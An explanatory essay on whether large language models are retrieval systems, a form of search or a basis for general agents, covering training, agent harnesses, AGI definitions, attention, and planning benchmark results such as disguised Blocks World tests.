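# Are large language models a dead end, a form of search, or a basis for general agentic intelligence?

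## How a language model becomes an agent, and three meanings of "search"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs, and companies now also use LLMs as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. Researchers disagree about how capable this method can make machines. Some think an LLM recombines what people have already written, much as a search engine retrieves it, and that general intelligence will need a different core. Others think the same models, with further training, tools and memory, already form the basis of general agents. A third group, between these two, expects LLMs to remain as one part of a larger design.

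Investors have backed different answers. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes two start-ups, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, that have each raised more than $1 billion to build something other than a bigger language model. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "search", which they apply to three different processes, and by "language model", which they use loosely for anything from a bare text predictor to a complete agent.

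### From predicting text to acting

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | preceding text). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on words such as "a" or "located". To produce text, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

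The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of mostly human text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, write the quantity that training pushes up as

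L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of preceding tokens used to predict it, and Θ is the model's weights, of which the largest models have more than a trillion. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A position adds −0.69 to the total if the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

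The formula has no term for truth or planning. Anything that improves prediction raises the score, and what improves prediction depends on the text. A network can continue a nursery rhyme from memorized wording. But the training text cannot contain every sum, so a network that can add will predict the digits of new sums better than one that cannot. A large part of the dispute is about how much pretraining produces abilities like this, which extend to problems not in the training text.

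A pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question put to it, so developers train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers instead, for example by running the model's code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. The model produces many attempts, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that passed. Much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, comes from this procedure.

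Training by reward complicates the claim that a language model "only predicts the next token". The model still generates one token at a time from a probability distribution, but that distribution now leans towards what passed the check rather than what a human author would probably have written next. This change should not be overstated, according to the article in Transformer, because most of what the models know still comes from pretraining, and the later training mostly refines how they reason with that knowledge.

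A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model in use as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Each call starts from the same weights. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because its software resends the earlier turns with each new message. Everything specific to the job has to fit into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation.

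The text in the context window can still change the model's behaviour considerably. If the prompt includes three solved examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, the model may solve a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, although *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't change the model's parameters. The examples no longer affect the model once they leave the window.

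An agent runs a language model in a loop. The Leiden textbook gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its records and passes results back. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policy controls for agents, describes a single turn of the loop. The harness gives the model the task and the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The model then outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If it outputs a tool call, such as "read this email" or "run the tests", the harness executes it, adds the result to the history, and calls the model again.

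This gives a system with fixed weights something like a working memory. The tenth action can depend on the results of the previous nine, and the agent can save notes to a file on Monday and read them back into its context window on Friday.

It also means that a claim about "language models" needs to specify which system it is about. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces a test built from unfamiliar games, says that base models, which have only been pretrained, can only memorise and interpolate between patterns in their training data, whereas reasoning models built on top of them can adapt to some tasks they were not trained on. So a critic who says that LLMs cannot do something and an engineer who has seen an agent do it may both be right if they are talking about different systems.

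### What would count as general

General agentic intelligence is the ability to pursue goals over many steps across the range of tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Most of the literature uses the older term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has two competing kinds of definition.

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others are based on learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of one model's results in those games, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. An early definition from 1997, quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines both. It requires a brain-like capacity to acquire and reason with general knowledge, and also usefulness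 in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues against the economic definition. With unlimited training data, developers can train a system to whatever level of skill they like at a given task, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle the next one. François Chollet, whose 2019 paper started the series, therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

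Driving shows how much the two standards differ. The article in Transformer says its writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. The software in Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. By the economic standard, a car that carries a paying passenger safely across town has done a driver's job, however much driving its software needed to learn. The learning standard measures that amount of driving.

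Both definitions have weaknesses. A large collection of narrow systems, each trained at great expense for one occupation, could satisfy the economic definition and still be useless when a new occupation appeared. The efficiency definition depends on which learning is counted. ARC Prize's games count only the moves a player makes after first encountering a new game, so they leave out a model's trillions of tokens of pretraining, as well as a human's evolution and childhood. A system that learned every job at half the human speed but ran in a million copies would also fail the efficiency definition, even though it would transform the economy.

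In September 2026 the two standards were applied to the same model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and announced that it likely marked the onset of AGI, a claim that Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, ties to the charter's wording about economically valuable work. Astra had used fewer actions than the median human player on nearly every level of ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and, unlike the world, are small and closed. The disagreement is therefore partly about vocabulary and partly about the factual question of whether a system that learns closed games quickly also learns open-ended work quickly.

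### Three things called search

*Document search* finds stored items that match a query. A web search engine collects and indexes pages in advance, then returns pages that somebody wrote before the query arrived.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that when language models appear to reason, they are doing what he calls *approximate retrieval*. This means rebuilding a likely answer from patterns in the training text, without exact lookup or any guarantee that the answer is right.

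*Solution search* means generating possible answers or plans and testing them until one meets the goal. A chess program searches in this sense when it examines thousands of move sequences rather than looking up a recorded game.

Fixing a small bug can involve all three kinds of search. Suppose a program averages a list of scores by dividing their sum by the number of scores. Its two tests require the average of 4 and 6 to be 5 and the average of an empty list to be 0. The second test crashes with a "division by zero" error.

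A programmer who uses document search pastes the error message into a search engine and finds a forum post. Its author recommends checking for an empty list and returning the special value "None" if there is one. The post shows who wrote it and when, and other readers may have left objections underneath. But the advice was for somebody else's program, and this one has to return 0 in that case.

Now the programmer gives the message and the faulty function to a language model that has no tools. Without fetching a page, it produces a guard clause that returns "None" for an empty list, using the function's variable names. Errors of this type often appear with repairs of this type in the training text, and the model's weights encode that pattern. The exact line may never have existed before, so "copying" is a poor description of the process. But the model has not run the code, and its repair is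 wrong here for the same reason as the forum's.

For solution search, the programmer puts the same model in a loop with the tests. A patch that returns "None" fails, as does one that stops with a clearer error message. A third patch returns 0 and passes both tests, so the loop ends. The tests serve as the verifier, which can be any program, proof checker or person that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. Passing them is evidence that the patch is correct, but that evidence is only as good as the tests. If the empty-list test had been the only one, a function that returned 0 for every list would also have passed.

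Coding agents mix these processes. They look up documentation, draft patches from what is in the model's weights, and run the tests. van Duijn and colleagues trace the pattern to work from 2023 on "self debugging", in which a model writes code, the software executes it, and the model uses the error output to repair it. A generator of random characters would also produce a working patch eventually, but for anything longer than a few lines it would take longer than the life of the universe. The model makes the list of candidates short enough to test. Each draft can therefore come from something like approximate retrieval, while the loop as a whole arrives at a program that no training document contained.

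The slogan that language models are "just search" makes a different claim under each meaning of "search". If it means document search, it is false of a model running on its own, because the weights hold no collection of pages to fetch from. Models can still reproduce some training text word for word, including newspaper articles, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) recounts. If it means approximate retrieval, it is a serious hypothesis about what happens inside the network, and evidence can count for or against it. If it means solution search, it is often true of agents, but it is not a criticism, since people looking for a proof or a bug also propose things and test them.

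### Attention as a soft lookup

There is one place in a language model where "lookup" is the literal description. Most current models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that stacks many layers. In each layer a step called attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. For a single token, attention computes

softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

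The vector q is the token's query. For each token that the layer may draw on, K holds a key vector and V holds a value vector. The product qKᵀ scores how well the query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

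Suppose that in the sentence "The swimmer sat on the river bank", the word "bank" attends to only two other words, "river" and "sat", whose scores after the division are 2 and 0. Softmax raises the number e to each score, which gives about 7.39 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, giving weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer returns 88% of the value for "river" mixed with 12% of the value for "sat", so later layers receive a representation of "bank" that reflects its riverside meaning. A dictionary on a computer would return one entry whole and ignore the other. Attention gets closer to this as the gap between the scores grows. With scores of 20 and 0, the second weight is about two billionths.

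Attention resembles memory in its mathematics as well as in its vocabulary of keys and values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) reviews the research that the physicist John Hopfield began in 1982 on networks that recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In a modern version of those networks, one step of recall is algebraically identical to attention if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) extends the comparison to the feed-forward networks. It describes attention as a short-term memory of the current text, which disappears when the run ends, and the feed-forward weights as a long-term memory, in which the key "Paris" can bring up the value "Eiffel Tower".

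The attention formula describes a lookup within the text in the context window, and it does not show that the whole language model is a lookup machine. The network computes the keys and values afresh from that text on each run, so a lookup among them is no evidence of a lookup among training documents. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* also limits its comparison between attention and Hopfield networks. A full transformer learns separate projections for queries, keys and values, runs many attention operations in parallel, inserts feed-forward networks between them, and passes the text once through a finite stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network settles into a single stored state.

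Lookups, including those in the feed-forward memory, can be combined to perform calculations. The logical operation NAND, for example, is a table with four rows that gives a result for each pair of input bits. Engineers can build an entire processor out of NAND gates, so a machine made of lookups can compute. Whether pretraining produces circuits that compute, or mostly a very large store of associations, is an empirical question about particular trained networks. The attention formula can't answer it, because the formula is the same in both cases.

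### From search engine to research agent

Language models and search are clearly linked in the history of products. A classical search engine returned links, and the user read the pages. Sadeddine and colleagues describe that arrangement as comparatively stable for 25 years. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, instead answered in its own sentences, using what it had learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, put its audience at more than 100 million people within months. It could not report events after its training or show where an answer came from. Developers addressed both problems by adding document search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Google began to show such answers above its links, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT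 a web search feature in October 2024. That feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the European Union in the six months to September 2025, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that 46% of ChatGPT queries used it.

ChatGPT already determines when a question needs a web search. A research agent repeats the process: the model writes a query, the harness returns results, and the model opens some of the pages and writes a narrower query for whatever is still missing, until it can draft a report with sources. Document search is now a tool that the model uses. Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT "the next step in the evolution of online search engines", even when it has no web access, because it serves the same need for information. This comparison by function is reasonable for their legal question, which is what duties ChatGPT has under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it is not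 evidence about how ChatGPT works.

### Replacement, component or basis

Views on what comes next fall roughly into three groups. On the *replacement view*, general agents need a different core method, and language models are a detour. On the *component view*, language models will be one part of general agents, but other essential parts are still missing. On the *basis view*, language models can become general agents through known means, such as more training by reward, better tools and longer memory.

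Real people fit these labels imperfectly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes close to the replacement view. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that learn an abstract model of how the world responds to actions, whereas a language model predicts individual words. But his best-known statement on the subject, quoted in Transformer, is weaker than his programme: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Because of the word "just", people who hold the component view could agree with it, as could many who hold the basis view. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience without human data. He also expects generative models of language and code to succeed without him, so he applies the replacement view to superintelligence and not to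 today's products.

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs holds a pure form of the component view. Cao argues that a model with a fixed architecture and fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce a truly new idea. Cao wants to combine the language model with a symbolic procedure, which manipulates explicit concepts and can revise them after deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is between this view and the basis view. He says existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, but gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI assumes the basis view in its announcement about Astra.

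Like "search", "dead end" has several meanings. It can mean that progress with language models will soon stop, that progress will continue but never amount to general intelligence, or that another route would get there sooner. The article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that progress will soon stop. That doesn't refute someone who calls language models a dead end because they think a different method would learn to drive from 50 hours of practice.

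Some of the disagreements between the camps are about facts, and their answers don't depend on how people define the terms. Can an agent whose weights never change, and which can learn only from its context window and notes, master an unfamiliar job as fast as a person? Do skills that a model gains on automatically checkable tasks carry over to tasks that have no checker? Does training on text enable a network to predict the effects of its actions? Can such a system discover things that weren't already in its training data? Replacement theorists and basis theorists should expect different answers to most of these questions.

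Other disagreements are about the meaning of terms such as "language model". Van Duijn and colleagues say they use it pragmatically, so that depending on context it covers any large transformer that processes language, images, code or tool commands. In that usage, a transformer that controls a robot arm can count as a language model. Someone who reserves the term for text predictors would see the same robot as evidence that language models were not enough. "Known means" is also ambiguous. An agent might combine a text-pretrained transformer with a new module that updates the weights every night from the day's work. Holders of the basis view and the component view could both have predicted this agent, but the former would call the module an extension and the latter would call it the missing part.

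The word "general" causes the same problem. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes how broad a system is from how good it is. On his account, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, so AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the entire internet. The two could agree on every answer a model will give and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Bach's standard, like ARC Prize's, also considers how efficiently the model learned.

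One practical way to sort such cases is to remove the contested word and ask each side what the system will fail to do. If both sides list the same failures, they disagree only about the word. Cao's claim passes this test because it rules out a language model producing a truly new idea on its own. Evidence could refute the claim once someone says in advance what would count as new.

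## The argument that language models retrieve rather than reason

Kambhampati's claim that language models perform approximate retrieval is the most developed form of the idea that they only look things up. His field is automated planning, in which programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal. He first made the case in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. The fuller version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), comes down to five steps:

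1. Training teaches a language model to complete text. This makes it an n-gram model, the kind that predicts the nth word from the n − 1 words before it, only with a very large n.
2. Completing text in this way is approximate retrieval, which offers no guarantee that the result is right.
3. Planning takes more than this. A planner has to fit actions together so that none of them undoes what another one needs. That usually means searching through combinations, and then establishing that the result works.
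4. A model trained on much of the web has met a great many solved problems, so retrieval alone can produce correct answers to familiar ones.
5. Success on familiar problems is therefore not evidence of planning.

Kambhampati compares the situation to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has read a list of interview questions.

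Steps 3 to 5 support the modest conclusion that a planning test needs problems whose answers a model can't easily recall, and it is hard to object to that. But Kambhampati also concludes that he has seen no compelling reason to believe language models plan or reason at all. That conclusion depends on the first two steps and on his group's experiments.

In the slides for his talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati also points out that a language model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. It will answer a trivial question no faster than one that no algorithm can settle. A program that was really searching would slow down on hard problems.

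### Blocks World and its disguise

Blocks World has been a standard exercise in AI planning since the early 1970s. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a hand can lift one block at a time if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue. The plan is to unstack blue, put it on the table, pick up orange and stack it on blue.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 600 such problems with three to five blocks each. The prompt explained the rules in English and included one solved example, and a program checked whether each plan worked. GPT-3 solved 1%, GPT-3.5 6% and GPT-4 34% (Kambhampati's essay gives 30% for GPT-4). When the researchers wrote the same problems in a formal planning notation, GPT-4 solved 12.5%.

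To test whether GPT-4 was working from the stated rules or from what it had learned about blocks, the researchers, Kambhampati among them, then renamed the actions and conditions. "Pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", "unstack" became "feast" and "stack" became "overcome". A block with nothing on it was now a "province", and an empty hand was "harmony". The rules didn't change, so every plan for the original problem translates directly into a plan for the disguised one. Conventional planning programs don't use the meanings of names, so they perform exactly as before.

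GPT-4 solved 26 of the disguised problems (4.3%), down from 206 of the originals. It solved 9% when the prompt asked it to write out the state of the world after every action, and 2% when the names were random strings. In a comparison described in Kambhampati's slides, five people each tried one disguised problem, with a $15 bonus for a correct plan, and all five solved theirs. The sample is very small, but it shows that the disguised problems can still be solved.

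The collapse is good evidence that GPT-4's 34% depended on the words, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 had no ability to plan, because misleading words might also interfere with an existing ability. Random strings aren't misleading, but they are harder to keep track of.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocks World problems, after which it solved about 20% of the test set. Kambhampati wrote that even if further training worked better, it would only turn planning into retrieval from memory, and so would not show that the model could plan. By this reasoning, a lot of possible evidence would not count against the argument, including much of what came later.

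### The same test on reasoning models

Reasoning models brought the first large improvement. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocks World problems and DeepSeek's R1 solved 97%, according to Kambhampati's group. On the disguised version, they solved 52.8% and 42.6%, respectively. The drop was still large, but both models did better on disguised problems than GPT-4 had on ordinary ones.

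*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to stop treating intermediate text as thought, explains these gains while still holding that models retrieve rather than reason. It argues that training on automatically checked answers gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the weights, so the model is still guessing but its first guesses are better.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the newest results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper first circulated as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and was later extended to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, such as running an elevator, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a warehouse. The problems were far larger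 than the 2023 problems. Those in Blocks World had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

| System | Problems | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Share of score kept | Reported by |
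|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocks World, 3–5 blocks | 34.3% | 4.3% | 13% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| o1-preview | Blocks World | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% | Kambhampati and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | Blocks World | 97% | 42.6% | 44% | Kambhampati and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | Eight competition domains | 43.6% | 25.8% | 59% | Corrêa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Eight competition domains | 56.9% | 42.2% | 74% | Corrêa and colleagues |
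| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight competition domains | 68.1% | 64.2% | 94% | Corrêa and colleagues |
| Scorpion Maidu | Eight competition domains | 65.0% | 65.0% | 100% | Corrêa and colleagues |

The two sets of problems differ too much to compare raw scores, but the share of its score that a model keeps when the problems are disguised is informative. GPT-4 kept about an eighth of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all of it. If Kambhampati's test measured dependence on familiar wording in 2023, it still does, and little of that dependence remains.

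A defender of the retrieval argument can reply that Gemini recognised the disguised puzzles. In four of the eight domains, including Blocks World, its intermediate text often identified the original puzzle from its structure. It never did so in the other four. If Gemini's score depended on recalled knowledge of the puzzles, disguising them should have lowered the score more in the domains where Gemini didn't recognise them. But it lost seven problems in each group, going from 104 solved to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, according to the counts that Corrêa and colleagues give for each domain. This rough check isn't conclusive, since a model might recognise a puzzle without any sign of it in the text, and Kambhampati has good reasons to distrust such text as a record of the model's internal processing.

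Gemini's results were also uneven. It beat the conventional planners in domains where the same few actions repeat many times, but it solved only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, against 34 for an older planner called LAMA. Language models also use far more computing power than is normal in the field. They need a cluster of graphics chips, while conventional planners often need one processor core and a few seconds.

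As for the argument from computing time, reasoning models do spend longer on harder problems, by writing more tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more tokens for the disguised problems than for the ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, even though the disguise doesn't change the length of the required plans.

### A method or a search?

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, offer a closer look at what such a model might be doing. The team works at Google DeepMind and tested a Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, on very large Blocks World problems where a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

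C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(T − 1)

The sum runs over the T blocks in the goal tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. Each block on top takes two actions to remove, unstack and put down. Every goal block except the bottom one then takes two more, pick up and stack. In one of their problems, block 3 has to go on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

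Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA and an optimal planner reached their limit at about 25. The researchers also rewrote the problems as abstract puzzles about detaching and attaching the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model still found shortest plans, though it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

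This accuracy is impressive, but the formula also shows that these problems need hardly any search. Someone who knows the trick can deal with one tower at a time, and the only difficulty is keeping track of everything. The conventional planners didn't have this trick and were limited to 60 seconds. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the towers harder to treat separately, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems. But it found the shortest plan in only 10% of cases, down from 21%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision". The model seems to have a good method for one kind of problem and to fall back on a clumsier one for others.

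Bohnet and colleagues interpret the model's intermediate text as a step-by-step simulation of the blocks. They note that its length grows in proportion to the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per step. Some of this growth is expected, because in the example they print, the intermediate text includes a draft of the plan, and a longer plan takes more tokens to draft. They also had access only to summaries of the intermediate text.

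Kambhampati's group rejects this kind of reading. They checked the workings produced by small models that other researchers had trained on the written workings of a search algorithm. A significant fraction broke the algorithm's rules, for example by removing items from a list that didn't contain them, yet some of these faulty workings ended in the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes related findings from other laboratories. In one experiment, strings of dots worked in place of readable intermediate text. In another, 30–60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati told the magazine that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, because it fills the context window with material that makes a correct answer easier to retrieve.

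These findings are good reasons not to assume that a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer, but they don't show that the model isn't reasoning. A network can compute something in its internal activations whether or not its output describes the computation. The experiment with dots is, if anything, evidence that this happens, since dots contain no information that could help the model recall an answer.

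Papers from 2026 still report the older pattern in older or smaller models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the actions and predicates in 40 Blocks World problems in stages. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% to 40%, mostly because the model produced more malformed or impossible actions. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions and found two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements of whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but barely improved judgements of whether a situation is reachable at all. Judging reachability requires some grasp of every possible sequence of actions, so a system without real search should struggle with it. It would be worth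 knowing whether the strongest models still show this gap.

### What an n-gram model would have to store

Kambhampati calls the model behind the original ChatGPT "a roughly 3001-gram model of language". Taken literally, an n-gram model is a table. For each run of n − 1 tokens, it records how often each possible next token followed that run in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 3,000, the number of possible runs is

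50,000^3,000 ≈ 10^14,097

A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 different runs of that length. Training could therefore fill at most one in every 10^14,084 rows of the table.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because nearly all of the possible runs are gibberish. But the result is the same even if only two tokens are plausible at each position, which leaves 2^3,000, or about 10^903, runs. If every token is allowed, there are 125 trillion possible runs of just three tokens, more than the ten trillion tokens of text.

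Apart from quotations and stock documents, almost every long prompt is new to the model, so it can't look the prompt up in a table. Older n-gram programs got around this by using only the last few words, which can't work for a plan of 200 steps. A language model has to respond to features that the prompt shares with its training text, and those features must be more abstract than the wording.

Kambhampati would probably accept this, since he says that the models mix and match and can't even memorise reliably. But then the term "n-gram" in his first premise adds very little support to his argument. If an engineer took a flawless planning program, let it read prompts of up to 3,000 tokens, and made it print its plans one token at a time, it would also be a 3001-gram model, because it would assign a probability to each next token given the previous ones. The label describes only the inputs and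 outputs, so the argument still has to establish whether the process between them is retrieval or planning.

### From stored text to stored methods

The arithmetic shows that whatever a model retrieves is usually abstract, but it doesn't show how abstract. For Blocks World, there are at least four possibilities, and each would break under a different change:

- Verbatim text, such as a solved problem from a textbook. New colours for the blocks would be enough to break it.
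- A template, meaning a fixed series of actions with gaps for the names. It would survive new colours but not an extra block.
- A procedure for one kind of problem, such as "move everything to the table, then build the goal tower from the bottom". It works for any number of blocks, but it would fail if the table had room for only three.
- A general algorithm, such as systematic search, which can take any set of rules and look for a plan. A smaller table would just be one more rule.

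In a 2023 essay on prompting, François Chollet described a language model as a store of small programs, such as one that rewrites a text in a given style. Part of a prompt selects a program and the rest is its input. The programs lie in a continuous space, so a model can also blend neighbouring ones into a combination that nobody wrote, but in Chollet's account it cannot reach a program far from everything in the store. On this view, models can do more than the word "retrieval" suggests, but they should fail at new tasks that require programs very different from the stored ones, while easily handling those that require similar programs.

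Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went looking for what two models actually draw on. The direct method would be to delete a document from the training data, train the model again and see how its answer changes. That is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

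Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on document x, and f for the log-probability of the answer. ∇L(x, θ) gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. H is a matrix describing how the overall training error curves around the current weights, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move. Multiplying by ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

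"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" estimates how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions they almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type, and many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method, such as a formula or some code for the slope of a line.

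The same model seems to recall facts from particular documents and to assemble calculations from general instructions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that its approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval. They are right if retrieval means fetching answers, but Kambhampati could say that the model retrieved the methods. The study is also limited to elementary mathematics that the models could already do, a small sample of their training data, and transfer within one type of problem.

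In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models first on abstract data generated by simple procedures, and then on language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the results of the second. Since the abstract data contained no facts, the models must have carried over some way of handling sequences. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular types of procedural data strengthened particular algorithmic skills.

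In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum. Another dealt only with the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two pathways gave 95. The same table entry was active in texts that weren't about addition, including a citation in which the year could be calculated from the journal's volume number.

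The model's addition mixes retrieval and calculation. By combining a lookup table of about 100 entries with an estimate of the sum's size, it can add pairs of numbers that never appeared together in the training text. This counts against the idea that models have only stored answers. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. That supports Kambhampati's distrust of what models write about their own reasoning. The researchers got a satisfying account of what the model was doing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

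This evidence best fits the view that language models mostly use learned procedures, along with some verbatim recall of facts and some more general components. The planning results also support this view. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocks World by the textbook procedure of moving every block to the table and rebuilding from there. Its success on the elevator problems with random names is harder to explain this way, because it showed no sign of recognising the problems and had to work out its method from the rules in the prompt.

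### Libraries and markets

If language models run on methods that people worked out and wrote down, it may be a mistake to compare them with a reasoner. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued this in Science in 2025. They class large models as cultural and social technologies, alongside writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. They think the useful questions about language models are the ones historians ask about the printing press, such as who gains from the technology and how it changes what a society knows.

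The comparison explains a good deal, including why models are so strong on subjects that people have written about at length, but it doesn't prove that models can't reason. Markets are also on the list, and they turn a great many separate trades into prices that no participant knew beforehand, so a cultural technology can compute as well as pass on what people already know. The comparison also fits a chatbot that answers a question better than it fits an agent that runs for days and changes files, since a library does neither of those things.

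### What the argument still predicts

By July 2026 Kambhampati was describing approximate retrieval as somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that the models mostly stitch together a plausible result from a growing set of examples instead of learning the algorithm behind a task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the 2025 criticisms of reasoning models as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said it was more productive to ask what the models can do.

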